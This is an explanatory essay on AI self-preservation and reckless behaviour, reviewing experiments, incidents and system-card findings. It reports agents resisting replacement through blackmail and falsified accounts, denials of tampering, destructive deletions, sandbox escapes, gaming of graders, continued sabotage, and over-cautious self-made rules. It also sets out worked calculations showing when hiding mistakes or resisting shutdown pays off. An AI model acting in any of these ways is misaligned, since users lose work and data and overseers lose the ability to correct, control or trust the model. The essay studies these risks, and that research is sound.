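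Dan Hendrycks, a machine-learning researcher who directs the Center for AI Safety, argues that natural selection is already acting on AI systems because companies compete to build them. Natural selection requires only that individuals vary, that some survive and reproduce better than others, and that offspring resemble their parents. There are many different AI systems, companies keep some and abandon others, and new versions inherit features from old ones.

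Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, reply that dog breeding meets the same three conditions, yet breeders have produced meek, obedient dogs by not breeding aggressive ones. The result of selection depends on who or what does the selecting, and so far people decide which AI systems to develop and release, which Boudry and Friederich call domestication. They don't think domestication guarantees safety, because people have also bred fighting dogs, and an army could select AI systems for how well they kill. They also agree with Hendrycks that AI systems that copied themselves and competed without human control would be very dangerous.

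A selfish AI system that understood how people were selecting it could hide its selfishness. Boudry and Friederich reply that this assumes the system is already selfish, which is what Hendrycks has to explain. That is a good reply to an argument from evolution, but a weaker one to the instrumental argument, in which selfish behaviour has another source. Their paper leaves the instrumental argument aside.

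In a separate essay for Human Progress, *Why HAL 9000 Was Afraid to Die and Real AIs Aren’t*, Boudry points out that a chess program tries to win but never resists being switched off, even when it is about to checkmate its opponent. Its goal applies only to the game and only while the program is running. Boudry thinks designers should give all AI systems conditional goals like this and make them indifferent to being shut down by authorised people. He also suggests setting a system's reward to zero if it resists shutdown in any way.

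The chess program is a weak comparison because it has no information about being switched off. Boudry and Friederich themselves expect developers to build systems that understand their own situation, since these would be more useful. An agent that reads its company's e-mail could learn that someone plans to replace it.

The rule about resistance also depends on people noticing when an agent resists. Suppose an agent has earned a reward of 20 and could earn another 80 by continuing to run. If it accepts shutdown, it keeps the 20. If it resists, it ends with 0 if people notice and 100 if they don't. Resisting has the higher expected reward whenever the chance of going unnoticed is above 20%. The rule is weakest early in a task, when the agent has earned little and has the most to gain by continuing.

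Boudry is right that self-preservation isn't inevitable, and Omohundro allowed for designers who counteract it. Their disagreement is mostly about what happens when designers don't take enough care. Designers of a language model train it on human text and then reward some of its answers, rather than specifying its goal directly, so they have to find out by experiment whether it tries to preserve itself.

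### Treasure behind a poison zone

Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, put language-model agents on a 30-by-30 grid based on Sugarscape, a 1990s computer model in which simple agents compete for food. An agent uses 2 units of energy to move and 1 to stay where it is, and gains 50 by stepping on a food source. If its energy runs out, it dies and disappears from the grid. Agents can send messages, share energy, reproduce, or kill a neighbour and take its energy. Masumori and Ikegami explained these rules to the agents but didn't tell them to stay alive.

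In one experiment, two agents started next to each other with 20 units of energy each and no food anywhere. Some models attacked, while others shared what they had or searched for food together until both died.

In another experiment, an agent had to go north and collect a treasure within 20 steps. The way was safe in some trials, but in others a poison zone blocked it, and the instructions warned that entering the zone would soon kill the agent. The table shows how often each model attacked in the experiment without food and how often it complied with the order to fetch the treasure.

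| Model | Attacked the other agent | Complied, safe route | Complied, poison zone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.3% | 100% | 33.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0% | 50% | 33.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0% | 100% | 33.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 100% | 33.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 100% | 83.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 100% | 100% |

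Four models complied in only 33.3% of the trials with poison. Three of them had complied every time when the route was safe. The fourth, GPT-4o mini, had complied in only half of the safe trials, so the poison explains little of its result. GPT-4o often stopped at the edge of the poison zone or turned back, and it averaged 11 hesitant moves. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro complied every time with hardly any hesitation.

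All the percentages are multiples of a sixth, which suggests six trials per model in each condition. A score of 33.3% would mean two trials out of six. A single model could fall from six to two by chance, but three models are unlikely to all do so.

Masumori and Ikegami don't define compliance, so it is less clear what the complying agents achieved. The three models that always complied made only about half as much progress as they had on the safe route. Agents may have counted as complying once they entered the poison, even if they died before reaching the treasure.

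In Masumori and Ikegami's experiments, Gemini 2.5 Pro killed the other agent for its energy in half of the trials without food, yet it walked into the poison every time someone told it to. Masumori and Ikegami conclude that some models have genuine survival instincts, but a strong wish to stay alive would explain only the attacks. It seems more likely that the model looked after itself when it had no other task and stopped doing so when it had one.

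The agents that stayed out of the poison don't fit Omohundro's argument either. An agent that values its survival only as a means of getting the treasure should enter the zone, because that is its only chance of success. These agents gave up the task to stay alive, so their self-preservation wasn't instrumental to the task. The agents that went in behaved more like the coffee robot, which has a reason to survive only if it can still fetch the coffee.

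### Points and pain

Fear of death is only part of what makes people careful. *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?* (Keeling, Street and colleagues, 2024) tested whether the threat of pain affects language models. Nine models played a simple game in which they chose 1, 2 or 3 and received that number of points. They were told to get as many points as possible. When the prompt didn't mention pain, every model chose 3 in all 50 runs.

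The researchers then told the models that choosing 3 would also bring a momentary feeling of pain. In one version, they rated the pain from 1 to 10, where 10 was the worst imaginable. In the other, they described it in eight steps from "extremely mild" to "excruciating". They ran each level 50 times. A model could avoid the pain by choosing 2, which gave one point less than 3. Choosing 1 gave even fewer points and avoided no more pain.

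On the numerical scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Cohere's Command R+ mostly took the 3 points when the pain was low and mostly gave up a point when it was high. The change was quite sharp. For GPT-4o, each extra level of pain cut the odds of choosing 3 to about a fifth. From the level where it was equally likely to choose 3 or avoid it, the probability of choosing 3 fell to about 17% one level higher and about 4% two levels higher.

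Other models didn't weigh the pain against the points in this way. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and PaLM 2 avoided the pain however mild it was. Meta's LLaMA 3.1 405B took the points at every level of the verbal scale, though higher pain ratings on the numerical scale made it more likely to give up a point. Claude 3 Opus never chose the number 3 on the verbal scale. It refused to play in more than three-quarters of the runs that threatened "extremely intense" pain. When the pain was "excruciating", it instead chose the number 1 in 46 of 50 runs, giving up an extra point for no benefit.

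On the verbal scale, Command R+ avoided "extremely intense" pain but, oddly, went back to choosing 3 when the pain was "excruciating". Keeling and colleagues think it may not have understood "excruciating" as the stronger word. If so, it was like an agent that gives harm the right weight but is wrong about how bad the harm is.

A companion experiment attached pleasure to the number 2 instead of pain to the number 3. Seven of the nine models gave up points more readily to avoid pain than to gain pleasure. This looks a little like loss aversion in people, though Keeling and colleagues suggest it could come from training that rewards models for being harmless, or from attitudes to pleasure in the text they learned from.

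None of these models could receive the pain the game threatened, and the researchers don't claim that any of them felt anything. They offer two main interpretations. A model may have learned how strongly pain motivates people and be imitating the choice a person would make. Or the model's own representation of pain may motivate it, which still wouldn't show that it has feelings.

Some of Claude 3 Opus's refusals suggest a third possibility, that the model had a trained aversion to pain in general rather than concern for its own pain. It wrote that it would not "engage with or encourage acts involving self-harm or pain, even hypothetically". It seems to have treated the game as dangerous content, as it might have if a person had proposed to hurt themselves. A general aversion to pain could be more useful than fear for oneself, because it can also cover other people's pain.

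Both experiments used models released in 2025 or earlier. Developers have since changed both the models and their training, so neither result can show how the more capable models of 2026 would behave. Even GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, which are from the same company and generation, responded to the poison in opposite ways in the Sugarscape experiment.

### Imitation, play or a goal of the model's own

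Masumori and Ikegami think that a program with no body avoided poison in a simulated world because it had learned to from human writing. People usually write as if staying alive matters, and a model trained to predict their words picks up the same way of reasoning. The model can therefore acquire some of the effects of natural selection from people who evolved, without evolving itself. This weakens Boudry's argument, because it could happen even if developers select only obedient systems.

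Boudry accepts that models imitate people but denies that the imitation reveals a lasting desire. In one test, the AI model Claude managed e-mail for a fictional company. When it learned that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair, it threatened to expose the affair unless he cancelled the replacement. Boudry argues that the model was just continuing the story, since every detail of the setup pointed to blackmail and other characters mourned the coming shutdown as if a friend were about to die.

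The Sugarscape instructions contained hints of this kind too. Nobody told the agents to survive, but at every step they received a report of their energy, their descendants and the number of steps they had "survived". The instructions also asked them to describe their thoughts and feelings. A model trained on text about evolution or on survival stories could easily predict that a character in this situation usually tries to stay alive.

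To test whether the models were treating the scenario as a game, Masumori and Ikegami added one sentence telling the agent that it was a player in a simulation game. GPT-4o's attacks fell from 83.3% of trials to 16.7%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's fell from 50% to zero. Gemini 2.5 Pro still attacked in half of its trials. The researchers suggest that GPT-4o had taken the original scenario as a real threat, since it behaved differently when told it was in a game.

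The drop suggests that GPT-4o hadn't already been treating the scenario as it treats something labelled a game, but it doesn't show that the model had wanted to live. The extra sentence may have changed the kind of character it was imitating from a desperate survivor to a friendly player. A person whose life was in danger probably wouldn't stop caring about it after reading one sentence.

A model with its own goal of surviving should protect itself even when nothing in the instructions suggests a survival story, and should give up other things to do so in many different situations. Gemini 2.5 Pro's behaviour in the poison zone is evidence against such a goal. GPT-4o is a better candidate, because it attacked its neighbour, kept away from the poison and gave up points to avoid severe pain. But those results come from three artificial settings, and a single sentence removed most of its attacks.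 Imitation that varies with the situation explains more of the evidence than a fixed wish to survive does.

Why an agent protects itself may matter less to the people it works with than what it does. Boudry himself warns against giving today's agents unrestricted access to e-mail and bank accounts, because a model that is only acting out a deception can still deceive someone. The explanation matters more for prevention, because if self-preservation comes from a scenario's wording, developers can avoid some triggers, though they can't predict every e-mail an agent will read.

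### Dangers that self-preservation leaves out

An agent that reliably avoids its own death still has no reason to avoid harm that leaves it running. A language-model agent that deletes a customer's only copy of their records is itself unharmed. The poison zone was unusual because the only danger was to the agent, whereas in ordinary office work almost all of the danger is to people.

An agent may also have very little to lose by dying. Many agents run only until a task is finished, so an agent near the end of its task has almost nothing left to protect, like a learning agent that is about to reach its time limit. An agent that expects its operators to restart it from a saved copy would expect only a delay. gentic.news' *After Survival* attributes to Omohundro the suggestion that an AI system could copy itself so that the death of one copy wouldn't destroy it completely. An agent with enough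 copies would have less reason to be careful with any one of them, much as a driver may take more risks in a safer car.

Operators could give the agent a larger stake in people's safety by shutting it down whenever it causes harm. Its survival would then depend on not causing harm, or at least on the operators not finding out. This can make the agent more careful if it can't hide its mistakes, but otherwise it may find hiding them easier than avoiding them.

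Suppose an agent loses 100 if its operators shut it down, which they do whenever they discover a serious mistake. The agent has a 20% chance of making one when it works quickly. Working carefully lowers this to 5%, but the agent loses 5 from the delay. If the operators discover 60% of mistakes, the expected loss is 12 for quick work and 8 for careful work, so the agent works carefully. Suppose it then learns to alter its records, so that the operators discover only 10% of mistakes. The expected loss falls to 2 for quick work and 5.5 for careful work, so the agent switches to working quickly. People then suffer four times as many serious mistakes, and the operators discover fewer of them than before.

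A stronger wish to survive wouldn't necessarily help. If the loss from a shutdown were ten times greater, the agent would work carefully again, but it would also have ten times as much reason to hide its mistakes better. When its permits were at risk, Cruise kept quiet about its driverless taxi dragging a woman along the road, even though the company had staff who could object.

### Harm done to survive

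In *Survive at All Costs*, Lu, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested how far language models would go to avoid being shut down. They first had four models act as the financial manager of a fictional company. Each agent read the year's accounts, calculated the profit and reported it to the board. The researchers told each agent that the board would replace it if the company kept losing money, and added a note to its instructions that nobody would monitor what it did to the underlying records.

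The company made money for two years and then lost money for three. The researchers ran this scenario five times with each of the four models. Every report for the profitable years was correct, so the models could do the job. For the losing years, 31 of 60 reports claimed a false profit, and in 23 of those cases the model also overwrote the records. When the researchers later asked whether they had changed the data, three of the four models denied it.

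A threat to an agent's existence might encourage this sort of concealment, but the experiment doesn't fully isolate the threat. The researchers didn't repeat the losing years with an agent whose position was safe, and some agents might have falsified the figures anyway to please the board. However, several models wrote in their reasoning that they were changing the figures to keep their job or avoid being replaced, which supports the researchers' explanation.

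Lu and colleagues also told the agents that dishonest work would get them dismissed. GLM-4.5 stopped faking its reports, but Qwen3 still faked them in 20% of runs, DeepSeek-V3.1 in 80% and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all of them. This second threat to their survival did not make the last two more honest. An agent that expects nobody to check the records has little reason to fear a penalty for changing them.

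The main test had 1,000 scenarios in 20 fields, including medicine, finance and military defence. In each, an AI system faced a crisis such as a better competitor or a public backlash. The system could act lawfully and probably be shut down, or save itself in a way that broke the rules or harmed people. The researchers asked 20 models, all from 2025 or earlier, to give one decision to show to users and one "true inner" decision that nobody else would see.

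The models chose the harmful option in 0.1% to 37.3% of the decisions meant for users and in 0% to 92.7% of the supposedly hidden decisions. GPT-5-Chat had the largest gap, choosing harm in 0.9% of the decisions meant for users and 92.7% of the supposedly hidden ones. Claude Sonnet 4 almost never chose harm in either case, but it refused to answer about two-thirds of the questions.

The hidden decisions are poor evidence of what a model would do. Asking a model for both a respectable answer and a secret one encourages it to make them different, as a novelist would. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that they can't establish a model's real thoughts by asking for them. When they asked three small models for only one decision, the models chose harm much less often. Llama 3.1 8B chose harm in 45.9% of its hidden decisions but 4.1% of its single ones. For Qwen3-8B, the rate fell from 25.8% to 8.2%.

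Even 4% would be far too high for an agent that manages hospital beds or weapons. But the scenarios offered only two options and described the harmful one as hard to detect. Real agents can usually do something else, such as ask for help, and their operators can give them better options than crime or shutdown.

Lu and colleagues changed self-preservation directly in the same three small models. They had each model answer questions as if it valued its own survival and as if it didn't, and measured the difference in its internal activity. This difference gave them a direction that corresponds to the trait. They added it while the model was answering to strengthen the trait, or subtracted it to weaken the trait. The table shows how often the models chose harm at different settings, where zero means no change.

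| Model | −4 | −2 | 0 | +2 | +4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1.8% | 3.1% | 8.8% | 29.2% | 21.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.3% | 2.5% | 3.7% | 4.7% | 7.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 5.2% | 6.6% | 7.5% | 8.1% | 9.0% |

Strengthening self-preservation made all three models choose harm more often, and weakening it made them do so less often. The effect was large in Qwen3-8B but small in the other two. At the highest setting, +4, over 60% of Qwen3-8B's outputs became endless repetition, which may be why its rate of choosing harm fell there.

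Changing the instructions had a similar effect. When the researchers stressed that the model's mission mattered most and that a shutdown would end it, Qwen3-8B's harmful choices rose from 8.2% to 46.4%, and the rates for the other two models more than doubled. Reminding the models of their value to society, or telling them to put long-term benefits first, raised the rates by less. This fits Omohundro's argument, because an agent with a more important task has more reason to stay on and finish it. But the mission instruction also said that a shutdown would make the model "useless", so it may also have prompted a survival story.

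These results support Boudry's advice to make AI systems indifferent to their own shutdown. But Lu and colleagues tested only choices in which a model had to cause harm to survive, so the results don't show that a system with less self-preservation takes more care in its ordinary work. Models also still made some harmful choices at the lowest setting, where none had much motive to save itself.

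## Language-model agents that cause damage while doing a task

In July 2025, an AI coding agent from the company Replit deleted a live database after its user had repeatedly told it to change nothing without his permission. The user, Jason Lemkin of the software founders' community SaaStr, was building an app with the agent. The database held records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies. When Lemkin asked what had happened, the agent replied that it had "panicked" after a database query came back empty. It also told him that he couldn't get the data back, but he managed to restore it.

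Lemkin mostly lost time and suffered worry, and anyone who relied on the records would also have been harmed if the data had been permanently lost. Replit's chief executive apologised, and the company began keeping live databases separate from those used for development. The agent lost nothing, and it wasn't protecting itself, because nobody had threatened to shut it down. In this it differed from the agents that falsified a company's accounts to avoid being replaced.

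The word "panicked" is poor evidence that the agent was afraid. A language model writes an explanation of its behaviour in the same way as any other text, and people who delete the wrong thing often say they panicked. Drew Breunig, who founded the software company Cmpnd, made a similar point in a later dispute about Claude, which the Vietnamese news site Soha covered in *Điều Anthropic thừa nhận về Claude*. He said asking a chatbot about its behaviour proves nothing, because it will almost always apologise, even for a correct choice.

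An agent can also cause damage by being too careful about the wrong thing. For *Agents of Chaos* (2026), Natalie Shapira and colleagues spent two weeks interacting with agents that had their own e-mail accounts and could run commands on a computer. A person who was not the owner of one agent, Ash, e-mailed it a secret and then asked it to delete the message. Ash had no tool to delete a single message, so it wiped its whole e-mail setup and reported that the secret was gone. The owner lost a working e-mail system, but the message was still on the e-mail provider's server.

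Ash went to great lengths to keep a stranger's secret, so it wasn't indifferent to harm. But it gave far too little weight to how much this would harm its owner. A stronger aversion to revealing secrets would have made the damage more likely.

### What Anthropic calls reckless

Developers see more of these incidents than outsiders do, and some publish them in system cards, which are reports on a new model's abilities and risks. In its system card for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026), Anthropic reports that a researcher asked an early version to end one evaluation that had stopped producing useful results. The model also ended all the similar evaluations that other people were running, despite specific warnings to be careful. The evaluations were expensive. Another early version put an employee's technical material on a public website against the employee's wishes.

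Anthropic calls such actions reckless when the model appears to ignore common-sense or stated safety constraints. It uses the word loosely, without implying anything about how the model assessed the risk, so a "reckless" model could have given the danger too little weight, given it none, or never noticed it. Telling these apart takes evidence of what happens inside the model.

Later in 2026, Anthropic described recklessness as "a willingness to take harmful actions in the narrow pursuit of a task" when explaining several incidents in which Claude models had caused trouble on the real internet during cybersecurity tests. In the incident that worried the company most, Claude Mythos 5 went to great lengths to upload a malicious package to PyPI, the public library where most Python software comes from.

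Anthropic also found a fault it calls biased reasoning in the same incidents. The models tended to ignore or misread evidence that they were on the real internet. A model with this fault could care fully about real victims and still harm them because it believes there are none. Like the agent in the pace model that underestimates accidents, it needs better information more than a stronger aversion to harm.

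Anthropic considers these incidents more serious than those in its earlier system cards. It therefore raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour from very low to low in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1.

After a long investigation of Mythos Preview, Anthropic was fairly confident that the model had been trying to finish the tasks people gave it, though by means they didn't want, and had no hidden goal. Nothing in the incidents suggests that it sought danger for its own sake. It took risks to finish its tasks, and too little held it back.

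### The seasoned mountain guide

Anthropic thought that Mythos Preview was its best-aligned model so far, meaning that its behaviour came closest to what the company intended. But it also thought the model probably posed a greater alignment-related risk than any earlier one. The company explained this by comparing the model to a seasoned mountain guide, who may be more careful than a novice but can still put clients in more danger, because people hire seasoned guides for harder climbs and follow them to more remote places.

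Suppose a novice guide has two accidents in every 1,000 trips, each injuring one client. A careful, experienced guide has one accident in the same number of trips, but it happens on a high ridge and injures all four clients on the rope, which is twice as many injuries as the novice's clients suffer.

A more capable model can do more harm when it acts wrongly, and its work is harder to check because it often chooses methods that an ordinary user wouldn't think of. It also succeeds so often that people give it more access and watch it less closely. Anthropic says this happened among its own staff, who used Mythos Preview more widely than earlier models and supervised it less.

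The comparison leaves out the danger to the guide. If the rope party falls, the guide usually falls with it, so a more dangerous route gives the guide a stronger personal reason to be careful. A model has no such reason, however powerful the systems people let it control.

The pace model shows how much this could matter. Suppose an accident on a harder mountain does twice as much harm to both guide and clients. The guide's own stake rises from 900 to 1,800, and the weight on harm to clients rises from 100 to 200. The guide's best pace then falls from 0.5 to 0.25, and the expected harm to clients falls from 2.5 to 1.25. An agent that gives the same weight to harm to others but has no stake of its own works at full pace on both mountains, so the expected harm it causes doubles from 10 to 20.

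Real guides don't slow down that neatly, and some die with their clients, but the calculation suggests that comparing a model to a guide is, if anything, too reassuring. When a model moves to more dangerous work, any extra caution has to come from the weight it gives to other people's losses or from limits that people set. Anthropic recommended one such limit, urging the organisations that received Mythos Preview not to use it where a reckless action could do harm that is hard to reverse.

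### Tests of destructive behaviour

Anthropic built two tests for this problem. One puts the agent partway through a job that is hard to finish without side effects, with little time and nobody available to give advice. Another AI model simulates the computer system, so nothing real can break. The agent fails if it disrupts other users or services, or if it gives up without looking properly for a safe solution.

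Mythos Preview took a destructive action in 0.3% of runs and gave up too easily in another 0.5%. According to *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, an online summary of the system card, the combined failure rate fell from 25.0% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.2% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.8% for Mythos Preview. The combined rate doesn't show how much of the drop came from fewer destructive actions and how much from giving up less often.

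Even a 0.3% rate can add up, because agents do so many tasks. An agent that faced a temptation like this 50 times a day would do something destructive about once a week. Most ordinary jobs are less tempting than the ones in the test, though, so the rate in everyday work should be lower.

For the other test, Anthropic searched its employees' sessions with Claude Code, its coding agent, for cases where a model had deleted files or stopped other jobs without permission. It cut each session off just before the damage and had the model being tested choose the next action. Mythos Preview was destructive less often than Opus 4.6, but the size of the difference depended heavily on which model had produced the original session. Both models acted destructively in fewer than half of the trials, even though every trial began at a point where a model had previously done so.

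Opus 4.6 is prone to get wrong the sessions that begin with one of its own mistakes, so the test makes it look worse than it is. When Anthropic repeated the test for its next large model, it used sessions from several models and averaged the results. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same model with different safeguards, describes the new version. Each model could take up to eight actions. Claude Opus 4.7 judged the actions without seeing the model's reasoning, so a persuasive justification there couldn't improve the score.

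Mythos 5 was about as likely as Mythos Preview to do something destructive, but the damage tended to reach further, for instance to a shared database instead of one person's code. Mythos 5 also went beyond the user's request more often than Claude Opus 4.8, an earlier, less capable model, and was more likely to bypass safety measures. Anthropic notes that it chose the sessions to provoke this behaviour and that destructiveness was still rare, with 1–2% of sessions flagged.

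These results suggest that improvement has not been steady. The seasoned guide in Anthropic's comparison is more careful than the novice, but Mythos 5 was less careful than Opus 4.8 as well as more capable, so both changes increased the danger.

Anthropic also tested what models do when a task is impossible, such as forwarding an e-mail that doesn't exist. A good agent reports the problem, but an overeager one may write the missing e-mail itself and send it. Mythos 5 was overeager in this way slightly more often than Mythos Preview or Opus 4.8. Instructions that discouraged the behavior lowered the rate, so part of the model's caution still depended on being asked for it.

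### Knowing that an action is off-limits

A model that breaks a rule may not have noticed the rule. Researchers can partly check this by identifying patterns of activity in the model's neural network that correspond to particular ideas, then seeing which patterns are active as the model chooses an action.

Anthropic examined the internal activity of Mythos Preview in several cases where it had behaved badly. Patterns associated with rule violation, security risk and concealment were regularly active during the action, even when the model's written reasoning didn't clearly show them. The company concludes that the model often recognises such actions as transgressive while taking them.

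Researchers studying Mythos 5 used a tool that turns the model's internal activity into short English descriptions. In one test, the agent tried to get around an instruction forbidding direct internet access. In its written reasoning, it described the attempt as a check on whether the network was working, but the tool's descriptions were of a deliberate trick. Anthropic warns that the tool sometimes invents things, and that a description shows only that the model associates its situation with an idea, not that it was reasoning about the idea or acting on it.

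In another test, security rules blocked the usual way of submitting a piece of code. The agent found a way to submit it under a colleague's name. In its written reasoning, it described this as "ethically questionable" and questioned whether it should be doing it, but it went ahead.

In cases like these, the agent has the relevant information, including the rule, but that information has too little influence on what it does. The same was true of S.M. with the snakes.

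A language model can learn rules without learning to follow them, because it is trained to predict human writing. It can't predict crime novels, court judgments and company policies well without learning what counts as breaking a rule. This knowledge is equally useful for writing about an honest clerk and about a thief. It discourages the model from breaking rules only if further training makes the model less likely to choose an action that it represents as forbidden.

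The finding leaves open whether such a model is reckless or indifferent to rules and harm, but other evidence makes reckless the better description. An indifferent model would break any rule that got in the way of a task, and Claude models don't do that. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, had Fable 5 run a simulated vending-machine business in which the less profitable competitors would be shut down. The model described price-fixing as "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation" and then tried to arrange it, but it refused to commit insurance fraud, even under pressure. It recognised that both were wrong, but only its judgment against fraud was strong enough to stop it. The low rates of destruction in the tests also suggest that such models are not indifferent.

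What the model gives weight to is less clear. It may recognise that an action is against the rules without recognising that somebody will be hurt. Fable 5 once reasoned that it could skip paying a customer because the customers were only part of the simulation. Some early versions of Mythos Preview tried to hide what they had done, which suggests they had represented how people would react, but not necessarily what those people would lose.

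An experiment could separate these possibilities by keeping the rule the same and changing the damage. An agent might find that deleting a set of files would break a rule. The files could have a backup in one version and be a hospital's only copy in the other. An agent that gives weight to harm should delete them less often in the hospital version, while one that responds only to the rule should delete them equally often in both. The researchers could also measure whether the patterns for rule violation are as active when a model decides to stop as when it goes ahead. Anthropic looked mainly at episodes that had gone wrong, so its findings can't show how often recognising a transgression prevents one.

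### How training creates an aversion

Developers have three main ways of making a model avoid harmful actions. They usually combine them, and they rarely publish the details.

The simplest method is to train the model on examples of good behaviour. A developer collects sessions in which an agent checks what a command would delete, sees that some of the files belong to someone else, and asks before going on. The model learns to predict each step, so it becomes more likely to act the same way. Many of the examples can come from other AI models. Anthropic also has a document called a constitution, which describes the values it wants Claude to have and directly shapes its training. Training on examples works best in situations that resemble them, so an agent that has seen a thousand careful file deletions may not be as careful with a running evaluation.

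Preference training uses comparisons between answers. Someone sees two responses to the same request and chooses the better one. Anthropic pays workers to make choices like this, though AI models can also make them. A separate network, the reward model, then learns to give each response a score that predicts the choices. If the scores of two responses are *a* and *b*, the predicted chance that people prefer the first is

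1/(1 + *e*^(*b* − *a*)).

If a response that asks before deleting scores 2 points more than one that deletes straight away, the formula predicts that people will prefer it 88% of the time. Training then makes the model more likely to produce high-scoring responses. The penalty for carelessness is the difference in score, which can reflect only what the people comparing the responses could see. If an agent deletes something important and reports that all went well, those people may prefer its response to that of a careful agent that stopped to ask.

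The third way is reinforcement learning on whole computer tasks, with a penalty for damage like the simulated fighter pilot's penalty for flying too low. This can teach an agent to be careful over a long series of actions better than comparing single answers can. But a program has to check for damage as well as success, and someone has to anticipate what damage the agent might do.

### When training rewards only success

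If the program checks only whether the task succeeded, practice can undo the other training. Suppose an agent can do a job carefully, with an 80% chance of success, or take a shortcut that succeeds 95% of the time but destroys someone else's work in one run out of ten. With a reward of 1 for success and no penalty for damage, the average reward is 0.80 for the careful method and 0.95 for the shortcut. The agent learns to take the shortcut because destroying the work doesn't reduce its reward.

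If the program always detected the damage, a penalty of 3 for each piece of destroyed work would lower the shortcut's average to 0.65, and the agent would learn to be careful. If the program detected only a third of the damage, the shortcut would average 0.85 and the agent would choose it again. With these numbers, the program has to detect more than half of the damage before the penalty changes the agent's choice. The agent gets no penalty for damage that the program never detects, just as the fighter pilot got none for a collision.

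Training records contain signs of this pressure. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview tried to get past a network restriction to fetch data that would make the task easier in about 0.05% of its training episodes, and succeeded in about 0.01%. These fractions are small, but a successful shortcut may earn a reward, which makes the model more likely to try it again. Mythos 5 sometimes decided what to submit by guessing what a hidden test would catch. It also justified getting around clear constraints by reading them very narrowly.

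A model trained in this way may learn to satisfy whoever is grading it. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 reasoned about graders more as its training went on, especially in practice tasks whose graders it could exploit. It almost never put this reasoning into words. The habit was weaker in ordinary use, and the company saw no significant effect on the model's behaviour when the stakes were high. If the habit did carry over, the agent would be averse to damage only when someone might notice it.

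Anthropic's researchers monitored the network's internal activity for warning signs during most of this training, and sometimes corrected a faulty practice task because of what they found. But they never used the signs to reward or penalise the model. Penalising it whenever its internal activity represented a rule violation might teach it to break rules without the violations showing in that activity, and the researchers would lose their best evidence of the problem.

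Caution also competes with developers' other goals. Anthropic asked Mythos Preview to review a draft of its findings on Mythos 5 and published the review, which Anthropic considered broadly reasonable. According to the review, staff had expected some of the regressions as likely results of decisions that improved the model in other ways. The review doesn't name those decisions or regressions, so the regressions may or may not have included more destructive behaviour.

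### How well the aversions hold

The worst incidents involved early versions of Mythos Preview, from before Anthropic applied what it calls some of its most effective training interventions. Employees reported a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all with those versions. The final model still took reckless shortcuts when little was at stake, but the company saw no more of the severe misbehaviour. This is good evidence that training can strengthen an aversion, although the changes in training aren't public.

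In a more recent test, Anthropic put its models in more than 1,800 scenarios inside a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed-off computer environment that an agent isn't supposed to leave. The agent could solve most of the tasks only by leaving the sandbox. The table gives the results from Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

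| Model | Released in 2026 | Scenarios in which it used something outside the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | June | 39% |
| Mythos 5.1 | September | 21% |
| Opus 5.5 | September | 3.3% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | September | 5.1% |
| Mythos 5.2 | November | 3.1% |

The rate fell to about a twelfth of its former level in five months, while the models became more capable. The gap between Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2 is about four scenarios and could easily be chance. The test measures whether a model crosses a boundary, not whether it destroys anything, but an agent that does either puts its task ahead of a limit it has reason to respect. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) also says that this model is much less likely than other recent ones to take actions that are hard to reverse.

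The newest models may behave better partly because they suspect they are being tested. Mythos 5.2 and its public version, Fable 5.2, voiced this suspicion more often than any other recent Claude model, and Help Net Security reports that this makes their behaviour in real use harder for Anthropic to predict. Anthropic had earlier tried weakening the internal patterns associated with this suspicion in Mythos 5, and the model's behaviour didn't change dramatically. That is reassuring about Mythos 5, but it may not hold for a later model that suspects tests more often.

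Tests can also miss behaviour that emerges in long sessions. Anthropic tested Mythos Preview for dangerous behaviour for 24 hours before letting employees use it as an agent. The testers found no reason to withhold it, and the most worrying incidents appeared only later, in everyday use. Many of the worst behaviours were rare and required a long series of actions on a connected computer, which was hard to reproduce in testing. The company has since added longer tasks, impossible tasks and scenarios based on real incidents to its tests.

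An aversion may also weaken once an agent has started to do something wrong. The UK AI Security Institute gave models a record in which they already seemed to be sabotaging safety research. Mythos 5 actively continued the sabotage in 14% of cases, compared with 2% for Mythos Preview and 1% for Opus 4.8. Mythos 5 never began any sabotage in the tests without such a record. The institute isn't sure how often an agent would meet this situation in real work. A frightened person often becomes more careful after a near miss, but an agent that takes its own earlier actions as a guide has less to stop it after the first breach, so small breaches can grow.

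Training can also make an agent too cautious. After the release of Fable 5.2, some users accused Claude of sabotaging their work. One, who runs a dating service, complained that it had quietly added a rule to ignore his customers' preferences about skin colour. Soha reports that Edwin Arbus, a spokesman for Anthropic, denied any sabotage and called the behaviour over-cautious. He said that during long tasks Claude sticks too closely to rules it has made up, and that the same thing happens with Opus 5.5 and in the company's own work. An agent that follows its own rule without telling anyone can do as much damage to a job as one that ignores its user's rule, and in both cases the user bears the harm.
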